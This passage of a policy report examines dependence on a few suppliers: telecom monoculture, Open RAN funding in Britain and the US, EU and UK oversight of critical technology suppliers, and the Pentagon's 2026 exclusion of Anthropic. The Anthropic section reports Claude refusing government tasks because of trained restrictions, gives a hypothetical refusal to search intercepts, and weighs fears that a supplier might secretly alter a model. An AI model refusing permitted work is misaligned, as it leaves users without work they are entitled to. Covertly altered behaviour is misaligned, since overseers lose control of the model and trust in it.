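Both failures came from trusted suppliers and involved no malice. They support the model's main point, that one fault can stop every system that shares the same software, but they cannot confirm its 2% figure. They also show that the number of suppliers is only part of the problem. CrowdStrike sent its update to all customers at once, and a gradual release could have limited the damage without any change in market shares.

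### The software monoculture debate

Security researchers debated the risk of relying on one supplier long before 5G, when the concern was Windows. *CyberInsecurity*, a 2003 paper by Dan Geer, Bruce Schneier and five co-authors, warned that a world in which nearly all computers run one operating system is a "monoculture", like a field planted with a single crop variety that one disease can destroy. An attacker who finds a flaw in the dominant system can use it almost everywhere, so the paper called on governments to encourage alternatives.

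Marcus Ranum, an early developer of firewalls, rejected the paper's conclusion. One objection to diversity is that an organisation with two systems needs staff who understand both, must install two sets of updates, and has less time to secure each one. Diversity can also help an intruder who needs only one way in. In the table, the chance of at least one failure nearly doubles with a second supplier. If the same were true of exploitable flaws, a spy would have more opportunities, though someone who wanted to shut down everything would have a harder task.

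A 1986 experiment also casts doubt on how much diversity different authors provide. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of the same program and ran each version through a million tests. Several versions failed on the same test far more often than expected by chance, partly because some problems were difficult for everyone.

For telecoms networks, outages are therefore a stronger reason for supplier diversity than espionage is. Chinese hackers entered American carriers through known flaws and stolen passwords, and adding another supplier would not have fixed either. But a second, separately developed core that can take over part of the traffic could have kept many of O2's customers online. Running two cores is expensive and requires regular tests that the second can take over, so the benefit has to be large enough to justify it.

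### Could the remaining suppliers fail?

Operators can also lose a supplier because it goes bankrupt or leaves an unprofitable business. According to Omdia figures in IEEE ComSoc's *Omdia on resurgence of Huawei*, worldwide sales of radio equipment fell from about $45 billion in 2022 to about $35 billion in 2024. One customer can make a large difference in such a market. Nokia lost much of its American business when AT&T gave Ericsson a contract worth up to $14 billion in December 2023.

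The immediate danger has since receded, and neither Ericsson nor Nokia looks close to failure. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 grew at their fastest rate in nearly five years, although Dell'Oro still expects a roughly flat market for several years. Ericsson's adjusted operating profit for the first nine months of 2026 was about 14% of its revenue, based on Shabeer's figures. Nokia's mobile sales grew by 5% in the third quarter, and the company expects a comparable operating profit of €2.1–2.6 billion for the year.

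If Nokia left the radio business, the effect would still be serious for countries that exclude Chinese suppliers. If the other suppliers took over Nokia's sales in proportion to their 2024 shares outside China, Ericsson would have about 70% of the remaining market and Samsung would have 13%.

Bans may make such an exit less likely, because they give Ericsson and Nokia customers that Huawei would otherwise have won. Pascal finds that Western suppliers have sometimes benefited in this way, especially in Europe and English-speaking countries. If weaker competition also lets them charge operators more, part of the extra money may fund the research that keeps a second trusted supplier in business.

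## What can governments do about dependence on a few suppliers?

Governments mainly fund research that might bring in new suppliers, or supervise the suppliers that customers cannot easily replace. Britain set aside £250 million and the United States $1.5 billion to open up the market for mobile equipment. No new major supplier has emerged yet, and Congress has taken back more than half of the American fund. Regulators began supervising banks' main technology suppliers only after November 2025 in the EU and in July 2026 in Britain, so there is little evidence yet about the results.

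### How Open RAN could help new suppliers

A base station consists of radio units, which send and receive signals, and computers that process those signals. One company usually makes both, because the link between them follows that company's proprietary design. A newcomer that makes only radios cannot sell them to an operator whose processing software works only with Ericsson radios. It would have to develop a whole system before winning its first contract, and in many countries that system would also have to support old 2G and 3G phones.

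Open RAN is a radio access network with published interfaces, so parts from different suppliers can work together. The O-RAN Alliance, an industry body founded in 2018, writes many of the specifications. An operator could buy radios from one company and run another company's software on ordinary servers. A new supplier would need less money to develop one part than a complete system, and an operator could try that part at a few sites.

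Making parts from different suppliers work together takes a lot of work. Four radio makers and three software makers give 12 possible pairs, and someone has to test each pair again after a major update. When calls drop, each supplier can blame the other. An operator that buys everything from Ericsson has one company to call, which is an advantage if it has few engineers of its own.

Open RAN is also better at encouraging competition than at preventing outages. Two suppliers protect a network from a total outage if each equips half the sites. But if one supplies all the radios and the other all the software, every site needs both. If each supplier again has a 2% chance of failing in any year, the chance of a total outage would be almost 4%, compared with 2% if one company supplied everything. The operator would have a backup only if it used different suppliers for the same part in different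 areas.

### Britain's £250 million fund

When Britain banned Huawei from 5G, ministers recognised that the ban could leave operators too dependent on the remaining suppliers. In its *5G Diversification Strategy*, published in November 2020, the UK government promised to support existing suppliers, attract new ones and speed up the development of open equipment. A year later the government and the mobile operators set a goal of carrying 35% of British mobile traffic over open equipment by 2030.

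The £250 million fund paid for research and trials. One competition gave about £36 million to 14 projects, and private partners contributed a similar amount, according to WiredGov's *Future RAN* (2026). Another awarded about £80.5 million for software, hardware and tests in crowded places, according to the UK government's *Open Networks Ecosystem Competition*. Together, the two competitions account for a little under half of the fund.

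One of the trials addressed a common doubt about whether Open RAN can handle very heavy traffic. From September 2023 to March 2025, O2, the American software company Mavenir and the University of Surrey tested it for settings such as major sports events, ISPreview reported. Such a trial can show an operator that the technology works, but it does not commit the operator to buying it.

The fund has closed, according to the UK government's *Open Networks Research and Development Fund*. In September 2024 an advisory council sent ministers a review of the whole policy, and its first recommendation was further intervention in radio access networks, according to the UK government's *Telecoms Supply Chain Diversification report Government response*. In the review, which the UK government has published, the council wrote that Open RAN was "moving to the mainstream" and that Nokia and Ericsson had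 promised compatible products. The council also welcomed the agreement to close 2G and 3G networks by 2033, which should help new suppliers because they will no longer need to support the old systems.

The promises from Nokia and Ericsson reveal a weakness in the 35% aim. The aim counts all traffic carried over open equipment, whoever made it, so Britain could reach 35% while buying everything from the two companies it already depends on. A better target would be the share of traffic carried on equipment from suppliers other than the largest two. That share has fallen since VodafoneThree dropped Samsung.

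### The American fund

In August 2022 Congress appropriated $1.5 billion for the Public Wireless Supply Chain Innovation Fund. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Announces $53 Million for AI-Native 6G Projects* (2026) describes the fund's original purpose as creating a range of cheap equipment that could rival Huawei's.

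NTIA had made 35 grants worth just over $550 million by February 2025, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2025). That July Congress cancelled $850 million of the fund. In March 2026 NTIA announced that it would make no awards in the third round and would focus instead on artificial intelligence in radio networks (NTIA, 2026).

| Round | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|
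| First (2023) | Laboratories and methods for testing Open RAN | 17 grants, about $140.5 million |
| Second (2024) | Open radio units | 18 grants, about $410 million |
| Third | Open RAN software | Cancelled without awards |
| Fourth (July 2026) | Artificial intelligence in radio networks | Up to $53 million available; applications closed on 9 September |

The second-round figures are the total minus the first round. Many second-round grants were for single components. Skylark Wireless received $10.1 million for an energy-efficient antenna system and Rampart Communications $10 million for signal processing in radio units, according to ExecutiveGov's *NTIA Awards $117M for Wireless Innovation* (2025). This fits Open RAN, which lets a small company specialise. The cancelled third round would have paid for software to go with the radios, which the programme also needed.

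The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NTIA’s Public Wireless Supply Chain Innovation Fund Award Process* (2026) also found faults in how NTIA chose the winners of the first round, which drew 125 applications. NTIA had designed an adequate selection process but did not always follow it, and it could not properly support its decisions on the applications that the auditors sampled. These faults make it harder to tell whether better projects lost, though they do not mean that the winners were poor choices.

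The fourth round has a different emphasis. NTIA's *Public Wireless Supply Chain Innovation Fund Grant Program* (2026) requires applicants to follow the open specifications, test a service in the field and show how an operator could make money from it. It offers up to $25 million per project, and applicants must pay at least half of the cost. NTIA (2026) planned to start making awards in the autumn.

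Requiring a business case is an improvement, because operators will not buy equipment just to diversify the market. However, the round also aims to promote exports of American AI technology, which could conflict with diversification. A network that needs specialised AI processors might have more software suppliers but depend on a single chipmaker. NTIA could reduce this risk by requiring each project to run on chips from at least two companies.

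### What operators have bought

The largest American order for open equipment was AT&T's 2023 contract with Ericsson. AT&T said 70% of its wireless traffic would run on "open-capable" equipment by late 2026. Open-capable equipment can connect to another company's products but does not have to. AT&T has brought in Fujitsu to supply some radios, but the contract replaced Nokia, which had supplied about a third of its network. AT&T therefore became more dependent on Ericsson while adopting a technology meant to reduce dependence on any one supplier. It may still gain some bargaining power, since it could add other companies' radios later without replacing Ericsson's software.

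Vodafone's experience is more encouraging for Samsung than for start-ups. In January 2022 Vodafone switched on its first British 5G Open RAN site in Bath, and it later used Samsung's software and radios in Devon. Samsung lost its expected British business after Vodafone's merger with Three, but in 2025 Vodafone chose it for Open RAN in Germany and other European countries. Open interfaces may have helped Samsung expand in Europe, but it was already the world's fifth-largest supplier and could afford to wait years for a large order.

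Rakuten Mobile has shown that Open RAN can serve a whole country. It launched in Japan in 2020 and had about 10 million customers by the end of 2025, although it lost large sums doing so. Rakuten built its network from nothing, so it did not have to connect new equipment to an earlier supplier's. EchoStar also built a new Open RAN network in the United States, but in August 2025 it agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T for about $23 billion and prepared to close that network. Smaller suppliers lost one of their most important customers as a result.

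Several of these suppliers have had financial trouble. Parallel Wireless laid off much of its staff in 2022, Airspan filed for bankruptcy protection in March 2024, and Mavenir restructured in 2025, removing more than $1 billion of debt and giving its lenders a large stake in the company. Sales of radio equipment were falling worldwide, and these companies had far less money than Ericsson to survive a bad period, so the technology is not necessarily to blame. But an operator that expects to use equipment for ten years has good reason to avoid a supplier that may not last that long.

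Open RAN works, but with 97% of worldwide radio revenue still going to five suppliers, it has not made the market noticeably more open.

The small size of the grants helps explain this, since all 35 American grants together come to about 4% of the maximum value of AT&T's contract with Ericsson. New suppliers need customers more than another trial, so governments would probably achieve more by helping operators buy the new suppliers' equipment. A government could pay the extra cost of installing and maintaining a newcomer's equipment at, say, 5% of an operator's sites, provided the operator kept it in normal service for several years. Some of the money would go to companies that fail anyway. Governments that find this too expensive will have to accept a market with two or three main suppliers and manage the consequences.

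### The EU's supervision of technology suppliers to finance

Banks have a similar problem with cloud computing, since few companies can run a large bank's systems. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, places the most important existing cloud companies under direct supervision as critical third parties rather than trying to create new ones. It does so because many firms depend on them, whether or not anyone distrusts them.

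Three EU authorities, for banking, insurance and securities markets, choose the suppliers together. Every financial firm must keep a register of its technology contracts. According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the authorities began by collecting these registers. They then assess each supplier against four criteria:

- how badly a large failure at the supplier would affect financial services, given how many firms use it and how large they are
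- how important those firms are to the financial system
- how far firms rely on the supplier for critical or important functions
- how hard it would be to replace, including the difficulty of moving data elsewhere

The authorities tell a supplier the result, and it has six weeks to respond with arguments and information. If they designate it, one of the three authorities becomes its "Lead Overseer". They choose the one responsible for the firms with the largest share of the total assets held by the supplier's financial customers. A designated supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months, or financial firms will no longer be allowed to use it.

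The first list, published on 18 November 2025, named 19 companies. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, they include Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology firms. Deutsche Telekom is also on the list. Banks therefore depend on a company that uses Huawei equipment in its German mobile network, so a complete assessment of a bank's risk has to include its suppliers' suppliers.

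The Lead Overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, for example to security or subcontracting. The supplier has 60 days to agree to follow a recommendation or explain why it won't. The overseer can publicise a refusal but cannot order the supplier to comply. National regulators can put pressure on the supplier through its customers and, as a last resort, tell banks to suspend a service or end the contract.

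DORA allows fines on suppliers that obstruct the overseer, for example by withholding information, but not on suppliers that reject its recommendations. The fines can reach 1% of a supplier's average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. A supplier with annual turnover of €100 billion could pay about €2.7 million a day, or about €500 million over six months.

Under this arrangement, a regulator's final threat is to order banks to stop using a supplier, which is least believable for the suppliers that matter most. If banks could easily leave a cloud company, it would probably not be on the list. Ordering them all to stop using Amazon could cause the disruption the regulator was trying to prevent. Inspections and public criticism may still work, because a cloud company wants to keep its other customers' confidence.

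### Britain's critical third parties

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, has monitored banks' reliance on cloud companies since 2018. In 2021 it concluded that this reliance could increase the risk to financial stability unless regulators had more direct oversight, according to HM Treasury (2024). Parliament created the powers for this oversight in 2023.

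The Treasury, Britain's finance ministry, can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* explains that a financial regulator would normally recommend the supplier first. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the company, which then has three months to respond. The whole process takes about six months.

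The detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they apply only to designated companies, and no company was designated for the next 18 months, as Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) points out. The Treasury announced its first designations on 10 July 2026. They cover parts of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) in *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026). The FCA, the Bank of England and the Prudential Regulation Authority have jointly overseen them since 13 July.

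These companies must map the systems and subcontractors behind their services to finance, test how they would cope with severe disruption, and report serious incidents to regulators and customers. British regulators can give them binding directions, which the EU's overseers cannot. The British regulators cannot fine a company, but they can criticise it publicly or limit the services it provides to financial firms. Neither regime is clearly stronger. A binding direction seems more useful than a fine if a regulator knows what needs fixing, but regulators first need information, and the EU's fines help them get it.

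Supervision could also increase concentration. A bank may assume that a designated supplier is safer than a smaller competitor that no regulator has examined, and give the designated supplier even more work. The British rules therefore forbid designated companies to suggest that regulators endorse them. Regulators should also check whether these companies' share of financial firms' business grows after designation.

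### Critical suppliers outside finance

A single supplier can cause similar harm in other sectors. In June 2024 a cyberattack on Synnovis, which runs pathology laboratories for London hospitals, disrupted more than 11,000 appointments and operations. Synnovis estimated its losses at £32.7 million. The UK government's *Designating critical suppliers* says that British law placed no general cybersecurity duties on such a supplier, even though hospitals could not work properly without it.

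The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, would fill this gap. It would also regulate data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, as Shelby (2026), in *The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, explains. The regulator for a sector could designate a supplier as critical if all of these conditions were met:

1. The supplier sells directly to an essential service, digital service or managed service provider that the regulator oversees.
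2. It relies on computer networks or systems to provide its goods or services.
3. An incident in those systems could disrupt the services that depend on it.
4. The disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life in some part of the United Kingdom.

The regulator would also have to consider whether customers could realistically buy from someone else after an incident, and whether other rules already deal with the risk. It would consult the supplier and any other regulators concerned. The supplier could appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, an independent court for disputes with public bodies, or later ask the regulator to end the designation.

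The first condition leaves out indirect suppliers. If three hospital suppliers all store their data with the same small company, that company may be the most dangerous point of failure. The health regulator still could not designate it unless it also sold directly to a regulated service. The regulator could partly address this by requiring the three suppliers to disclose and manage their own dependencies.

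The duties remain undecided. Ministers would set them in later regulations, according to the committee debate in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 12*. The government has promised that the duties will be no stricter than those on the services being supplied. This limits suppliers' costs, but a company on which a whole sector depends can do more damage than any one of its customers, which is a good reason for stricter duties.

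MPs also debated a more direct limit on concentration. An amendment in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026) would have required managed service providers to keep their customer numbers below a "critical risk threshold". A cap would reduce the damage from one failure, much as the 35% limit did for Huawei, but it would force some customers to leave a provider they had chosen, perhaps for one with weaker security. A cap based on how essential the customers are would make more sense than one based on their number, since an outage at ten hospitals would do more harm than one at a hundred small offices.

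The Bill was not yet law in early December 2026. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The power to designate critical suppliers will need further regulations after that. Martin (2026) reports in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn* that in November a House of Lords committee said the Bill fell short of the security standards the country needs and asked ministers to give regulators enough resources to enforce it. Resources will matter because regulators must study whole supply chains to identify the critical suppliers.

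### Supervision compared with removal

In August 2026 ministers proposed adding a very different power to the same Bill. Under the "vendor-related directions" listed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), a minister could order companies in energy, water, transport, health and digital infrastructure to stop buying from a supplier or to remove its equipment. The power resembles the one used against Huawei but would involve more secrecy.

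The Record's *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* reports that ministers would not have to designate a supplier publicly or send it a copy of the order concerning it. They would normally consult the supplier first, but could skip this for national security reasons. They would usually have to name the recipients of an order, but not the supplier it concerned, and would report the number of orders to Parliament each year.

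| | Removal of Huawei from British 5G | DORA | British critical third party | Proposed British critical supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main reason | Distrust of the supplier | Financial firms' dependence on it | The financial system's dependence on it | Essential services' dependence on it |
| Who designates | A minister | Three EU authorities | The Treasury | The sector's regulator |
| Effect on the supplier | Loses its place in the network | Stays, under inspection | Stays, under binding rules | Stays, under security duties |
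| Status in December 2026 | In force; final deadline in 2027 | In force; first list November 2025 | In force; first four companies July 2026 | Not yet law |

A supplier would therefore receive a hearing and a right of appeal if a regulator considered it essential, but might never learn why it had lost its customers if a minister considered it hostile. The government can justify some of this difference, since a hostile supplier could use a warning to hide evidence or do damage before it leaves. But a supplier considered hostile also loses much more than one considered essential, and it cannot correct a mistake in an order it has never seen. Ministers could let a special advocate challenge secret orders on the supplier's behalf.

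Supervision works only if the supplier wants the service to succeed, as when inspectors help a careless cloud company improve its backups. Inspections cannot make a hostile supplier trustworthy, which also limited what Britain could achieve by inspecting Huawei.

When a government distrusts a supplier that is hard to replace, it needs to supervise the supplier closely while customers prepare to leave, and then remove it. Immediate removal could cause the outage that the government fears, but supervising the supplier indefinitely would leave the source of the risk in place.

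### Exit plans and second suppliers

Customers remain responsible for their dependence on suppliers even when supervisors are involved. DORA requires financial firms in the EU to consider, before signing a contract for a critical or important function, whether they could easily replace the supplier and whether they already depend on it for other services. They must also have an exit plan that they have tested sufficiently and review periodically. DORA allows but does not require firms to use several suppliers.

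Few customers use such a plan, so most plans have never been tested in practice. Britain's competition authority found in 2025 that fewer than 1% of cloud customers changed supplier each year. Technical differences between suppliers make switching difficult, and cloud companies have also charged customers for taking their data out. The low switching rate does not prove that exit plans would fail, because satisfied customers have no reason to leave.

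Leaving a supplier can also cause an outage. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts from systems run by its former owner, Lloyds, to a new platform. The bank had prepared for years, yet up to 1.9 million customers lost access to their accounts, some for weeks. Regulators later fined TSB £48.65 million. Even a planned move can go badly, so a bank should not count on switching suppliers within days after its current one fails.

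Firms' backup plans can also conflict. Suppose three cloud companies each have 100 units of capacity and use 70. If one fails, its customers need 70 units elsewhere, but the other two have only 60 to spare. The customers' plans cannot all succeed, though each might look sensible alone. Only a supervisor that sees every firm's plan can notice the shortage, which is one of the best arguments for collecting the registers that DORA requires.

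Keeping a second supplier ready avoids much of the delay in switching, but full duplication is expensive. Engineers have to maintain two versions of a system, keep their data synchronized, and perhaps give up features that only one cloud company offers. Using two clouds also gives little protection if a bank runs the same faulty security software on both, as the CrowdStrike outage showed.

Storing backups with a second supplier is a cheaper form of multiple sourcing, and it has worked at least once. In May 2024 Google Cloud accidentally deleted the account of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. UniSuper had copies of its data in two Google locations, and the error deleted both. It recovered its data because it had also stored backups with another company, but members could not see their accounts for about a week.

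The best approach depends on how long people can do without a service. A pension fund may manage for a week if its records are safe, whereas a payment system or an emergency call centre needs a second system that can take over within minutes. Regulators could test banks' exit plans by choosing one critical service a year at each large bank and asking the bank to run it for a day without its main supplier. They could then publish the results without naming the banks, to show how many of the plans work.

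## What happened when the Pentagon designated Anthropic?

In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, from its supply chain under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic had refused to let the military use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal judge in California struck down the section 3252 designation in August. The D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA exclusion in September, and it was still in force in late November.

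### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

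The Pentagon used a version of Claude called Claude Gov, with looser terms than those for ordinary customers. The terms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these terms.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans, so limiting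 the Pentagon to lawful surveillance might not protect them.

On 9 January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every AI contract. In February, a Pentagon spokesman said the department did not want to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or develop weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, Anthropic's limits would have blocked little that the Pentagon planned to do. The dispute was mainly about whether a supplier should have any say over lawful military operations.

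Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

### The public statements and the formal orders

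In a social media post on the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped an aircraft manufacturer with military contracts from using Claude to answer emails about its civilian planes.

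On 2 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, completed a four-page memo on the risk. Hegseth made determinations under both statutes the next day, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered officials to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The California judgment dates this order to 5 March, while *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a Bot Mutiny news report that quotes the appeal ruling at length, gives 6 March.

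| Measure | What it meant for contractors | After the two rulings |
|---|---|---|
| President's statement | No direct duty; it told agencies to stop using Anthropic | California judge ruled for an injunction against it |
| Hegseth's statement | No business of any kind with Anthropic | Struck down |
| Section 3252 determination | No Anthropic products in covered work on national security systems | Struck down |
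| FASCSA determination | No Anthropic products or subcontracts in covered work for the Pentagon | Upheld and in force |

The formal determinations were therefore much narrower than Hegseth's statement. Under either statute, a contractor could keep using Claude in business unrelated to the Pentagon. The government conceded in California that no statute authorised the wider ban, and argued that Hegseth could not have meant his statement literally. But he never withdrew it, and in March the government's lawyer would not agree to an order blocking it. Contractors had reason to take the statement seriously, because the Pentagon could quietly stop hiring companies that ignored it.

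The removal order was also broader than section 3252. It covered all Pentagon systems and networks and required officials to write the restriction into all current and future contracts with defence companies. FASCSA's wider scope gives the Pentagon a firmer basis for removing Claude from ordinary office systems.

### Removal and replacement in practice

Civilian agencies acted quickly on the President's statement. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform. The State Department, the Treasury and others began cutting off access, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders.

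On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, issued a preliminary injunction against the President's order, Hegseth's statement and the section 3252 designation. The injunction left the Pentagon free to choose other AI suppliers by lawful means. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA exclusion while it considered the case. Civilian agencies could therefore use Claude again, but the Pentagon could keep excluding it.

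OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, had announced its own Pentagon deal on 27 February. The disruption also affected some companies with no military work at stake. One Anthropic partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. That estimate assumed the broad bans would take effect, but the injunction blocked them within a month. It is therefore a poor guide to what the FASCSA exclusion alone has cost the company.

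It is less clear how far removal went inside the Pentagon. According to a summary published with the D.C. Circuit docket, the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude. But the government argued in California that Anthropic had not lost its federal contracts. The 180 days ran out in early September, but there is no public figure for how much Claude the Pentagon had removed and no public account of what it had installed instead.

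Meanwhile, other officials wanted Anthropic's newest technology. In April the company announced Mythos, a model it planned to deploy for defensive cybersecurity, and Amodei discussed possible cooperation with the White House. Judge Lin cited press reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA had begun using it. If the reports are correct, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was adopting an Anthropic model while other parts of the department were removing theirs. The Pentagon might justify an exception for a particularly useful tool, but an exception would also suggest that a less drastic measure than full exclusion was available.

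### The Pentagon's case

A commander needs to know before an operation that a tool will work. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests, including requests for help making biological or nuclear weapons. It also trains the model to follow general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. The D.C. Circuit found that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users.

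Suppose an analyst asks Claude to search thousands of intercepted messages for a hostage's location, and Claude refuses because some of the senders are American. The search may be legal, but the analyst could lose hours finding another way to do it. Testing would reveal many such refusals in advance, but no test can cover every request an analyst might make.

Contract terms can add to the uncertainty if the two sides interpret them differently. Michael cited an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports identified the contractor as Palantir, a defence software company, and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood, and Amodei told officials that the company had no objection to the use. Michael nevertheless wrote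 that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

The America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter important technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. This argument is serious because a refusal caused by cautious training could do as much harm in an emergency as one caused by malice.

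The evidence that Anthropic posed an unusual risk was weaker. Michael's memo warned that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic gave undisputed evidence that it cannot access a model after the Pentagon has installed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new version before they approve it. In the California case, the government dropped its claim about interference during operations and relied on the risk that Anthropic might secretly alter a future version.

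Claude's best-documented refusals occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian agency using the commercial version of Claude, not Claude Gov. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Other companies' models also refuse some requests, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. However, Anthropic's refusal to accept the contract term set it apart. The Pentagon could reasonably see this as a sign of how the company might train later models, but it had no evidence that Anthropic planned to do so secretly.

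### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that its openness about its limits distinguished it from a saboteur, who hides what he is doing. It told the Pentagon in writing which uses it would not permit, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Pentagon was free to end the negotiations and buy from someone else, as Judge Lin agreed.

The Pentagon's conduct also made its fears harder to believe. In February, Hegseth had considered treating Claude as essential to national defence. Michael sent Amodei new contract language on 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

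That email could have an innocent explanation, since an agreed contract might have removed much of the risk. But the government said in California that it feared secret changes to Claude regardless of its contractual rights. If that was its real concern, signing a contract with Anthropic would not have solved the problem.

Anthropic's argument is less complete on subcontractors. A department that stops buying Claude may still receive software from a contractor that depends on it. Judge Lin pointed to ordinary procurement rules that restrict subcontracts with suspended or debarred companies. One rule she cited exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products, so it might not have covered some uses of Claude. The Pentagon could have put its own restriction in the contracts that mattered most. This would have taken longer than a general exclusion but caused less damage to Anthropic's other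 business.

### The California judgment

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March because Congress requires companies to bring FASCSA challenges in the D.C. Circuit. The courts therefore applied different statutes to largely the same events:

| Question | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
| Does Anthropic fit the definition of a supply chain risk? | No, because it covers covert acts by an adversary | Yes, because motive does not matter |
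| Did the Pentagon need to give notice first? | Yes | No, given the need to act quickly |
| Was less drastic action available? | The Pentagon had not shown that it considered any | The Pentagon could choose a clean break |
| Did the government punish Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Anthropic won most of its claims | Pentagon won, 2 to 1 |

Judge Lin thought that section 3252, which refers to "an adversary", described hidden attacks, not a supplier's public position on a contract. She reasoned that a company does not become an adversary by asking difficult questions or negotiating stubbornly, because otherwise the Pentagon could exclude any supplier it considered arrogant.

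She also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Hegseth declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but nothing in the documents showed that anyone had considered them. His letters to Congress left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who ran research and engineering, wrote it while he was negotiating with the company.

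On free speech, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied partly on the government's own statements. Hegseth had attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael's memo cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The judge concluded that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial motive for the government's actions, and that the government had not shown it would have taken them anyway.

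She also ruled that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before damaging its reputation and barring it from federal work. That ruling relied on Hesai's victory in the D.C. Circuit nine days earlier. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, along with some claims against agencies that had taken no relevant action or only interim steps.

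### The D.C. Circuit's reasoning

The dispute over the statute centred on the words "manipulate" and "deny" in FASCSA's definition of supply chain risk. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to behave in certain ways, and that this training denies the Pentagon a function if it makes Claude refuse a military task. The judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the definition covers a company's actions regardless of its motives.

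The majority applied the same reasoning to Anthropic's evidence that it had no remote "kill switch". It accepted that the company shapes Claude through each new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using models that "remain trapped in amber". Judge Lin had given more weight to the Pentagon's ability to test new versions and decide when to install them. Her point is strong for any single version, but a military that rejects every update will eventually fall behind.

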